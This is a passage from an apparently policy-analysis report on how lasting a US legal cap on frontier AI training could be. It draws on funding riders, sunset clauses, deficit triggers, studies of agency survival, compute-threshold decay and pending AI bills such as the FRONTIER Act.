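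NASA also went further than the rider required in 2013, when it barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets. It reversed itself after Wolf pointed out that the law covered only bilateral meetings. An AI rider that restricted contacts with Chinese laboratories could easily discourage permitted safety talks in the same way. If it restricted the government's own talks with Beijing, the President would probably repeat the constitutional objection.

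| Restriction | Wording | Length of life | Way round | Effect on private research | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | No underground test after September 1996 unless a foreign state tests | Binding for 20 months; no test for 34 years | Release clause; experiments without nuclear yield | None, since only the government tests | Expensive substitutes for testing |
| Anti-satellite tests | No test against an object in space unless the Soviet Union tests | About 3 years | Aiming at stars | Almost none | An unproven weapon |
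| Low-yield warheads | No research that could lead to a new weapon under 5 kilotons | 10 years | Exceptions, such as safety work on existing weapons | Almost none | Scientists may have avoided permitted studies |
| Embryos | No federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed | Since 1996 | Private money to obtain cells, federal money to study them | Still legal; companies and some states paid | Delay and duplicate laboratories |
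| Guns | No federal money to promote gun control | Since 1996 | None needed, since research was allowed | Still legal, but scarce | Two decades of thin evidence |
| Edited embryos | The FDA may not accept applications for trials | Since 2015 | Treatment abroad | Stops trials but not laboratory work | Blocks a treatment for inherited disease |
| NASA and China | No bilateral work without authorization or certification | Since 2011 | Multilateral projects; certification | Little | Lost joint science |

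### Why a funding ban would miss most AI labs

Private companies pay for the largest American training runs. If Congress barred federal agencies from funding runs above a certain size, some national laboratories and universities would have to stop, but the leading companies could continue. Beijing would gain almost nothing from such a promise. To restrain the companies, Congress would have to regulate them directly, as a proposed ban on superintelligence would.

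A funding ban could reduce what the government knows. Federal grants come with rules on ethics and reporting, and the embryo rider left private embryo research largely outside them. If public researchers had to stop working with large models, the government would also have fewer experts of its own to check the labs' safety claims.

The rider on edited embryos suggests a stronger design. If a law required a license for any training run above a threshold and treated unanswered applications as refused, Congress could impose a moratorium by denying the regulator money to accept applications. Congress could then reconsider it every year without amending the licensing law, but a rival would have to worry that any spending bill might end the moratorium.

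Opponents could use a rider against the cap as well. Since December 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the department could not use its funds to prosecute people who fully complied with those state laws. A similar rider could stop a commission from enforcing a training cap while the cap remained law. Letting the commission keep its license fees might not prevent this, because Congress can write the rider to cover fees too.

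### Making restraint depend on a rival

A ban that ends if the other side breaks its promise is easier to accept because it limits what a country can lose by restraining itself alone. It also gives the rival a reason to comply. The anti-satellite rider shows that such a ban can work when both sides can detect violations.

Small nuclear tests are much harder to detect. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that American officials accuse China of hiding a test in June 2020 by muffling the explosion. The test-ban organization's network had picked up a faint signal, but the organization's head said it was too small to identify the cause. China denies testing. American officials have also disagreed with each other. The CIA's director said that Russia and China had both tested, but the admiral nominated to lead America's nuclear forces told senators that neither had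 carried out an explosive test.

Training runs would be difficult to verify too. Outsiders can see how much power a data center uses, but not whether its chips are training one large model or serving millions of customers, so few could disprove a President's claim that China had cheated. If there were a 10% chance each year of such a claim, mistaken or invented, American restraint would have only a 43% chance of lasting eight years.

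The wording of the condition therefore matters. Under the 1992 test ban, a test by any foreign state released the United States, so tests by India and Pakistan ended a restraint aimed largely at Russia and China. The law set no minimum size for a test, named nobody to decide whether one had happened, and did not provide for restoring the ban afterward. The anti-satellite rider was better on two of these points because it named the Soviet Union and required the President to certify a test.

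Congress could write an AI cap that names the country whose violations would justify suspending it and defines a violation in terms of computing operations. The law could require technical inspectors to report the evidence before the President acted. It could then let him suspend the cap for perhaps 90 days at a time, after which the cap would return unless a new finding justified another suspension. None of this would help if the inspectors could not get into Chinese data centers, and Beijing would presumably want the same access to American ones.

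## The record of sunset clauses, automatic triggers and scheduled reviews

An AI cap can become outdated even if every country obeys it. Congress can prepare for this in three ways, which differ in what happens if it later does nothing. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date. An automatic trigger changes a legal duty when a stated event or measurement occurs. A scheduled review requires an official to report or decide by a certain date, but the old rule stays in force until somebody changes it.

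### The case for temporary laws

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if Congress does nothing. Congress can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, but passing any law is so difficult that this default matters a great deal. Supporters of a temporary cap have to pass a new law to keep it, whereas a permanent cap stays in place unless its opponents can get a repeal through Congress.

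Some of the founders wanted some laws to have expiry dates. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry supported one for a tariff law because a President or a single house could otherwise block its repeal. A rival that wants an American promise to last values a statute mainly because repeal can be blocked in this way.

Gersen's best argument for temporary laws is that they help legislators deal with new risks. Legislators know little when they first act, and a recent disaster may have frightened them into doing too much. An expiry date makes them decide again when they are calmer and know more. Lobbyists also have less reason to mislead legislators they must face again in a few years.

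However, better information does not guarantee a better decision. Gersen notes that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. Companies may also avoid expensive changes if they expect a law to lapse. An AI lab could keep buying chips to use after a cap expired, and Congress might then conclude that the cap had achieved little. But some effects can outlast a temporary law, according to *After the sunset*, so a lab that had built a safety-testing team might keep it.

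Repeated deadlines also lead to bargaining. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that the threat of expiry lets members of Congress extract more from interest groups, which must win the same benefit repeatedly. A 2010 congressional list contained 251 expiring tax provisions, up from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s. Kysar favors a general presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is convincing for taxes but that she applies it too broadly.

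An AI cap shares features with both sides' examples. It addresses a new and uncertain risk, the kind for which Gersen recommends temporary laws. But it would also affect a few very rich companies, which could spend heavily on every renewal while the public paid little attention.

### Laws that lapsed and laws that lasted

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed. George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never held a vote on one, and the ban lapsed that September.

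If the ban had been permanent, those 52 senators could easily have blocked its repeal. The House passed a new ban in 2022 by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not vote on it. An AI cap with an expiry date could lapse in the same way, even if most senators and the President supported it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had a more powerful defender. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Critics object mainly that the agencies can also search these messages for information about Americans. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The government says over 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing draws at least partly on this collection (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

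Section 702 nevertheless lapsed in June 2026. In April the House had voted 235 to 191 to renew it until 2029, in a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Attempts to pass a short extension also failed, with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026).

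The lapse has had little practical effect so far. A court approves the surveillance for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval remain in force for the full year, so collection can continue until March 2027. In November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the volume of messages had not fallen substantially, but he warned that companies might begin to refuse orders.

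Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Trump officials want the surveillance power renewed before Democrats take over Congress in January, because the new majority would probably demand stronger warrant rules. The deadline gives Congress influence because the President wants to keep the power. A President who disliked an AI cap could wait for it to expire, so a deadline would give Congress no such influence over him.

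Congress could copy the section's approach by keeping licenses under an AI law binding for a year after the law expired. A short political dispute would then not immediately release every lab from its license terms, and Beijing would have a year's warning before the restrictions ended.

Temporary laws can become permanent too. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times, once after letting it lapse for about a year, and made it permanent in February 2016 as part of a trade bill. Internet companies and their customers benefited from the ban, and its main opponents were state and local governments that wanted the revenue. The draft clause that would override state AI laws for three years could also become permanent if labs came to depend on it.

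Presidents can sometimes keep a restriction in force after its statute expires. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed for most of the 1990s and again in August 2001. Each time, the President declared a national emergency and continued the export rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The second arrangement lasted until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. This approach worked, although the maximum fines were much lower until Congress raised them in 2007.

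The export rules survived because Presidents of both parties wanted them. A President who opposed them could have ended them by not renewing the emergency. Emergency powers would also be less useful for capping American labs, because the emergency law mainly concerns foreign transactions and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in the 2026 tariff case.

### The deficit triggers of 1985 and 2011

With an automatic trigger, Congress makes an unpopular decision in advance, so that it does not have to vote on it again. The best-known example is the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985. It set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling from $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, the act required these steps:

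1. The White House budget office and the Congressional Budget Office estimated the deficit and the cuts needed.
2. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, reviewed their figures and reported the required cuts to the President.
3. The President had to order those cuts, half from defense and half from other programs. Social Security and some other programs were exempt.

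In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the second step by seven votes to two. The Comptroller General was executing the law because he had to interpret the act and judge the facts. But Congress could remove him from office, and the Court held that Congress may not control an official who executes the law.

Congress then voted for the first year's cuts itself, using the act's fallback procedure. In 1987 it solved the constitutional problem by giving the trigger to the White House budget office, whose staff worked for the President, and it postponed the balanced budget to 1993. The trigger also depended on a forecast, so officials could avoid cuts by predicting strong growth or by moving a military payday into the next budget year. In 1990, when the act would have required enormous cuts, Congress replaced the deficit targets with spending limits. In 1991, the original deadline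 for a balanced budget, the deficit was $269 billion.

The trigger in the Budget Control Act of 2011 was harder to manipulate. The act limited annual spending through 2021 and gave a bipartisan committee the job of finding further savings. If the committee failed, the limits would fall automatically, cutting both defense, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and domestic programs, which mattered more to Democrats. The threat was supposed to force a deal, but the committee failed and the lower limits took effect.

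Congress then raised the limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?*. The 2011 act had set the 2018 limits $187 billion below the earlier spending path, and the 2018 deal restored $143 billion of that, according to figures in the Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*. The limits for 2020 were due to fall by 10%, according to its *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*, but Congress raised them by about 3.5% instead. The Senate Budget Committee also counts nearly $1 trillion in spending under adjustments to the limits for such things as wars and disasters.

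The 2011 trigger had some effect, since the 2018 limits were still $44 billion below the earlier path. It also forced both parties to negotiate before they could spend more. But the cuts hurt both parties, so both had a reason to undo them. A trigger that tightened an AI cap would probably last longer if at least one party still wanted the tighter cap when the date came.

### Scheduled reviews under the Clean Air Act

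Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific panel. The agency has often been years late. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, after a court ordered it to finish a review. The new limit was a tenth of the old one, so the delay probably left some children exposed to harmful levels.

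The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) misses a deadline. A judge can order a decision by a certain date but normally cannot dictate what the EPA decides. In 2011 Barack Obama told the EPA to drop a stricter ozone limit, partly because the next scheduled review was only two years away. The EPA completed that review in 2015, two years late and under a court order.

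When a review is late, the existing rule stays in force. For an AI cap, this would reassure a rival at first, but the cap would weaken as labs learned to do more with less computation. Congress used a stronger design in a 1984 hazardous waste law, which banned companies from burying certain kinds of untreated waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. This gave the industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency met most of the deadlines. An AI law could likewise lower the training threshold automatically if the regulator failed to finish a review on time.

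### How a fixed computing threshold ages

Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after four years a lab can match a system trained at that threshold with 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the lab needs only about 7.7 × 10²² operations. The law would cover neither run.

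Nobody knows the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three to 60 times. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors stopping the development of more advanced AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found reductions of between two and 400 times a year, with a median of about ten. It calls this method quite unreliable because there were so few models to compare.

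| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after two years | Needed after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is hard to believe, because a single modern AI chip can do that much work in several hours. The other rows also assume that progress continues at a steady rate, which it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, small labs gain less than the averages suggest, and a cap that stopped runs from growing might also slow efficiency gains.

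The same threshold can also cover too many models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and that some runs have probably already passed 10²⁶ operations. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass that threshold, including some whose models are not especially dangerous.

Lowering the threshold makes it harder to enforce. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a month-long run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 100,000 chips, one of 1.2 × 10²⁴ takes about 1,200, and one of 7.7 × 10²² takes about 75. Inspectors could easily miss a room with 75 chips but would be very unlikely to miss a data center with 100,000. Barnett concludes that governments would eventually have to restrict some AI research as well, because no threshold would work if one consumer chip could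 train a dangerous model.

### Expiry, an indexed threshold or agency revision

Congress could set the cap to expire after four years and then write a new one. Legislators could then choose a better measure than computing power, and a useless cap would lapse. But without a new law, there would be no cap. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the policy that would apply without it. A senator who thought the cap badly outdated might still vote to renew it if the alternative was no limit, but a President who wanted no limit could veto the renewal. Beijing would know the expiry date from the start and would have good reason to keep its spare data centers until then.

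An indexed threshold would fall each year by a factor fixed in the law, without a vote or an official's judgment, so a President would need a new law to stop it. But the factor could be wrong. If the threshold fell threefold a year while the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold, then after four years the threshold would be 16 times too high to catch an equally capable system. If the computation needed fell only twofold a year, the threshold would be about five times lower than necessary. Congress could tie the index to measured progress instead, but estimates of progress differ so widely that whoever chose the measurement would largely choose the cap. After *Bowsher* and *Slaughter*, whoever made that choice would probably have to answer to the President.

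A regulator could correct these errors within months by revising the threshold within limits set by Congress. It could also respond to changes that no index measures, such as labs improving a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem. The weakness of this approach is that the President controls the regulator. In the earlier example, a commission could move the threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations. Those limits would stop a hostile President from removing the cap, but they would not let a careful regulator keep up with more efficient training.

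A combination would work better than any of these alone. The law could lower the threshold threefold each year by default and let the regulator raise or lower that default by up to a factor of ten after publishing its evidence. Each adjustment could expire after a year, so a hostile regulator would have to defend a looser threshold every year. The cap itself would have no expiry date. Even at its loosest, the threshold after four years would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the original. If progress were sixfold a year, the regulator could lower the threshold to 1.2 × 10²³, which would still be slightly too high to keep pace.

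## Statistical studies and survey experiments

People remember the Medicare payment board and the Rusal vote partly because such fights are rare. Political scientists have followed hundreds of agencies, laws and programs over several decades to learn how often a new President or Congress undoes what it inherits. Nearly all of this work predates the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal, so it describes protections stronger than most of today's.

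### How often Washington abolishes agencies

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the common belief that federal agencies are permanent. He used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created since 1946, excluding advisory bodies, and recorded whether and when each ended. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although the article prints 62%.

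He then estimated how politics changed an agency's risk of ending in any given year. The risk was about 67% higher when the President was from a different party than the President under whom the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than tripled when full control passed from one party to the other. An agency created by statute had about half the risk of one created by executive action, which fits the short lives of executive orders on AI.

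The main weakness is that Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions changed, even if most of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The Atomic Energy Commission would also count as ended in 1974, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing reactors. The 59% figure therefore overstates how often a policy ended. It also excludes agencies that kept their names but stopped doing their jobs.

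### Whether insulation makes an agency last

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used nearly the same list to test whether agencies shielded from the President last longer. His statistical model of agency lifetimes controlled for an agency's size, its function and the politics at its creation.

| Feature | Agencies with it | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
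|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% of the list | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than if created by executive action |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 39 | Close to 60%, against 20% for others |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 59 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on members from one party | 23 | More than twice as high |
| Led by a board or commission | Not given | About a third as high as under a single administrator |

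The last row is surprising because Congress usually gives fixed terms and party limits to commissions. In the model, fixed terms multiply an agency's median lifetime by about 1.5, a party limit multiplies it by about 3.2, and the commission form halves it. Together, these estimates imply that a commission with fixed terms alone would last about three-quarters as long as a similar agency with a single head and no protection (1.5 × 0.5), and that adding a party limit would raise this to about two and a half times as long.

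These figures are rough. Only 23 agencies had a party limit, and the estimate for fixed terms could easily be due to chance. The data cover just 52 years, so the 50-year odds depend heavily on the shape of the curve Lewis chose.

His explanation is that insulated agencies keep their policies close to what the middle of Congress wants, and Congress has little reason to abolish an agency it likes. The middle of Congress moves much more slowly than the presidency, which can swing from one side to the other in a day. As support, he notes that agencies with fixed terms and party limits lasted longer, even though these features do not make an agency harder to abolish. But he had no measure of what agencies did, so he had to assume that insulated ones stayed closer to Congress.

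An agency can also survive without staying independent. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's finding that Presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments. The Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would both count as survivors in 2026, even though Trump fired members of each and put his own choices in charge. The case histories are a better guide here than the survival figures, because a rival cares whether the commission still enforces the cap.

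*Slaughter* also undermines an assumption behind the 2004 estimates, that a fixed term stops a President from firing the person who holds it. If Lewis is right about why insulated agencies last, they should now be shorter-lived, because their policies will follow the President's and Congress will have less reason to defend them. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the conservative think tank AEI, gives a more hopeful view, arguing that protection from removal is only one part of independence, alongside features such as clear statutory mandates and appeals to the courts. The weak result for fixed terms gives this some support, though the other features had their effect in a period when Presidents rarely tested the law on firing commissioners.

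Durable agencies can also make policy harder to coordinate. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the waterways so that transport would be "no political football." As President, he complained that transport policy had become incoherent, and he came to favor a single department. An AI policy split among several insulated bodies could have the same problem.

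### When Congress rewrites its laws

A statute can remain in force while later Congresses change what it requires. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied how long significant federal laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer than those written by diverse ones, and laws passed when the House and Senate disagreed were more likely to be amended later. According to the Grantome summary of their follow-up project, simpler and less divisive laws also lasted longer.

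This seems to clash with Krehbiel's model, in which a party that passes the strictest cap it can get may be giving up durability. Both can be right, because a unified majority can write a clear law with fewer compromises to repair later, but that law is still vulnerable to amendment or repeal if it is far from what the pivotal senators want. The Russia sanctions law of 2017 had both advantages, since one party controlled the government and almost nobody voted against it. An AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would need the agreement of a Democratic Congress and a Republican President, so it would start out among the less durable laws, those passed under divided government.

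Amendments are an imperfect measure of broken promises because an amendment may strengthen the law. They also miss cases in which a President ignores a law. Congress did not amend the TikTok ban during the year in which Trump declined to enforce it, so the law counts as stable by this measure.

Congress can also change a law's effect by changing its funding. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress often ended or restructured them, and often changed their funding. Programs were most at risk when the parties' shares of seats had shifted substantially since the Congress that enacted them. This agrees with the cases of budget reconciliation and funding riders, in which a majority weakened a law it could not or did not repeal. An AI cap might fare worse than the average program, because most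 domestic programs have beneficiaries who will defend them.

Outright repeal follows a similar pattern. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes a study of major repeals between 1877 and 2012. Repeals were more likely after voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and the Senate were far apart politically. Congress was especially likely to repeal tax laws and wartime laws. An AI cap adopted during an arms-race scare might be as vulnerable as a wartime law if people came to think the danger had passed.

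For landmark laws since the 1950s, the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after passage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*. Carpenter and Lewis's model of agency lifetimes, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, offers a possible reason. Abolishing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be confident that they want it gone. The earlier example of a rival's decision assumed that a statute had the same chance of survival at every election. If AI laws instead followed the pattern of landmark laws, a cap's risk of repeal would keep rising after it survived its first election.

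### Whether independence changes results

Central banks are the only insulated agencies for which researchers have a large international sample and a shared measure of success. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and by 8.5% in Spain, which had one of the least. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without the drawback that Rogoff's model had predicted. A simple correlation across only 16 countries could not establish that independence caused the difference in inflation.

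In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 and counted how often each bank's governor changed. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors predicted inflation much better than legal independence did. Argentina's central bank changed its governor almost once a year, whatever the length of the legal term.

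Turnover could also be partly a result of inflation, since governors may lose their jobs when inflation is high. And a governor may keep his job by doing as he is told. Arthur Burns ran the Federal Reserve for eight years, which would count as independence in these figures. A foreign government judging an American AI commission could still learn something from counting commissioners' departures.

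Later research suggests that the link with inflation is real but less dependable. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined 59 earlier studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*. They found that journals had favored results showing a benefit, but some benefit remained after they corrected for this. In another paper that year, they used data on more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005, let the effect differ between countries, and found no general relationship.

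Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) instead follows one country through time. Drechsel used archives to count more than 800 personal contacts between Presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Since many contacts are harmless, Drechsel used what historians know about Nixon and Burns to separate pressure from ordinary business. He estimated that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level raises prices by about 8% in the long run, with little or no gain in output.

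This is a large effect, but it depends heavily on one episode, so it is open to the same doubts about how far Nixon's pressure moved Burns. The data also end before Trump made the pressure public. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2019), by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, found that investors expected slightly lower interest rates within minutes of Trump's tweets attacking the Federal Reserve, so they evidently thought it might give way. But in September 2026, under a chair Trump had chosen, the Fed raised rates.

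### Whether protected policies would have lasted anyway

All the comparisons between protected and unprotected policies face a selection problem. Congress chooses which policies to protect, and it may give the most durable designs to those that would have lasted anyway.

Insulated agencies can survive more often than others even if insulation has no effect. Suppose Congress creates 100 agencies, 50 popular and 50 unpopular. Popular agencies have an 80% chance of surviving and unpopular ones have a 30% chance, whether or not they are insulated. If Congress insulates 40 of the popular agencies and 10 of the unpopular ones, an average of 35 of the 50 insulated agencies will survive (32 + 3), compared with 20 of the 50 others (8 + 12). A researcher who could not measure popularity would find survival rates of 70% and 40% and might attribute the whole gap to insulation.

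Lewis tried to deal with this by controlling for each agency's function and for the political conditions when it was created, such as divided government. The results held up. But he acknowledges that the ideal control would be how much support an agency had from the groups it served, and he had no measure of that.

The objection has more evidence for central banks. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent bank and stable prices. Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Xavier de Luna found in *Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (2008) that most of the rich countries they studied had brought inflation down before they made their central banks more independent. In those countries, the reform cannot have caused the initial fall, though it may have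 helped to keep inflation low.

The bias can also make insulation look weaker than it is. If politicians insulate the policies whose opponents they expect to win, as Moe argued, many of the protected policies in a sample will end early, as the Medicare payment board did. For AI, the direction of the bias probably depends on who passes the law. A cap with support in both parties would last longer than the average statute, but only partly because of its design.

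*Slaughter* may provide better evidence, because the Court took protection away from many agencies at once, for reasons unrelated to each one's popularity. Researchers can now compare what those agencies did before and after June 2026, although Trump had begun firing their members a year earlier and results will take years.

### Whether anyone believes American promises

Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a government's promises become more believable to other countries when its legislature takes part in making them, because the legislature can show early whether it will support carrying them out. Part of her evidence came from how European Union members put single-market rules into national law. Countries whose parliaments were closely involved, such as Denmark, tended to do this more reliably. The sample is small, and Denmark differs from its neighbors in many other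 ways.

Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) examines thousands of American agreements and finds that, among those concluded between 1982 and 2012, treaties approved by the Senate lasted longer than executive agreements. The law does not readily explain this difference, since a President can leave either kind about as easily. Presidents may send the Senate the agreements that already have wide support. If they take this harder route mainly with promises they expect to last, Beijing can treat the choice as evidence of a promise's durability, even if the Senate's vote binds nobody.

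Rachel Myrick's *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022) reports a survey experiment in Britain that prompted randomly chosen respondents to think about political polarization in the United States. They viewed relations between the two countries more negatively than other respondents did and were less interested in future partnership. Random assignment removes the selection problem, but the experiment measured only the immediate reaction of ordinary people in a friendly country. Chinese officials, who already know about American polarization and have far more at stake, may respond differently.

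In opinion polls, foreign trust closely follows American elections. The Pew Research Center has asked Germans for years whether they have confidence in the US President to do the right thing in world affairs. The share who did was 86% in 2016 under Obama, 11% in 2017 under Trump, 78% in 2021 under Biden and 18% in 2025 under Trump again. Across 24 countries in the 2025 survey, the median was 34%. In the same survey, 55% of Canadians named the United States as their country's most important ally and 59% named it as the greatest threat. These questions are about a President or a country, and people may dislike a President but still expect a statute to hold. Even so, one would expect such swings if foreigners thought American policy depended on who won the last election.

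Lohmann's work suggests that punishment for a broken promise would have to come mostly from inside the United States, and experiments have also measured this domestic punishment. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a President in a hypothetical crisis. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher if he threatened to use force and then backed down than if he had stayed out from the start. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a President could avoid much of this penalty by saying that new information had changed his mind.

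That excuse would nearly always be available for AI, because new test results arrive every month and few voters could judge them. A new President would need it even less than the one who made the promise, because he would be breaking someone else's word.

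## AI bills in Congress, compared by what each would bind

In early December 2026 the United States had no general law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The closest thing to a national commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, so any company can abandon it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that two weeks before the signing, Trump had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax."

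Voters then gave Democrats both houses of Congress. On December 1, Lau and colleagues put the margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and 259 to 173 in the House, with three seats unsettled. Even if Democrats won all three, they would need 11 Republican senators and 28 House Republicans to reach the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes that override a veto. An AI law before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or that many Republican votes against him.

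Public opinion might make a revolt more likely. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures against data centers, so some may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

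Only the chip export restrictions looked likely to pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors of the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed safety bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they later split it because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23.

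The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not cap training. Its requirements increase with the size of the company:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and must report serious safety incidents to the government.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
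- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organization. This body judges whether the company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote and could normally dismiss them just as easily.

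The bill would also let the Secretary suspend a model's training, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, but the Secretary would not have to act.

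These orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore bind a President more tightly if he wanted more restraint than if he wanted less. He might still be able to impose a cap for another reason, such as carrying out a deal with China, but only if another law allowed it.

The computing threshold has a similar bias. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a threshold.

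### State laws that a President cannot repeal

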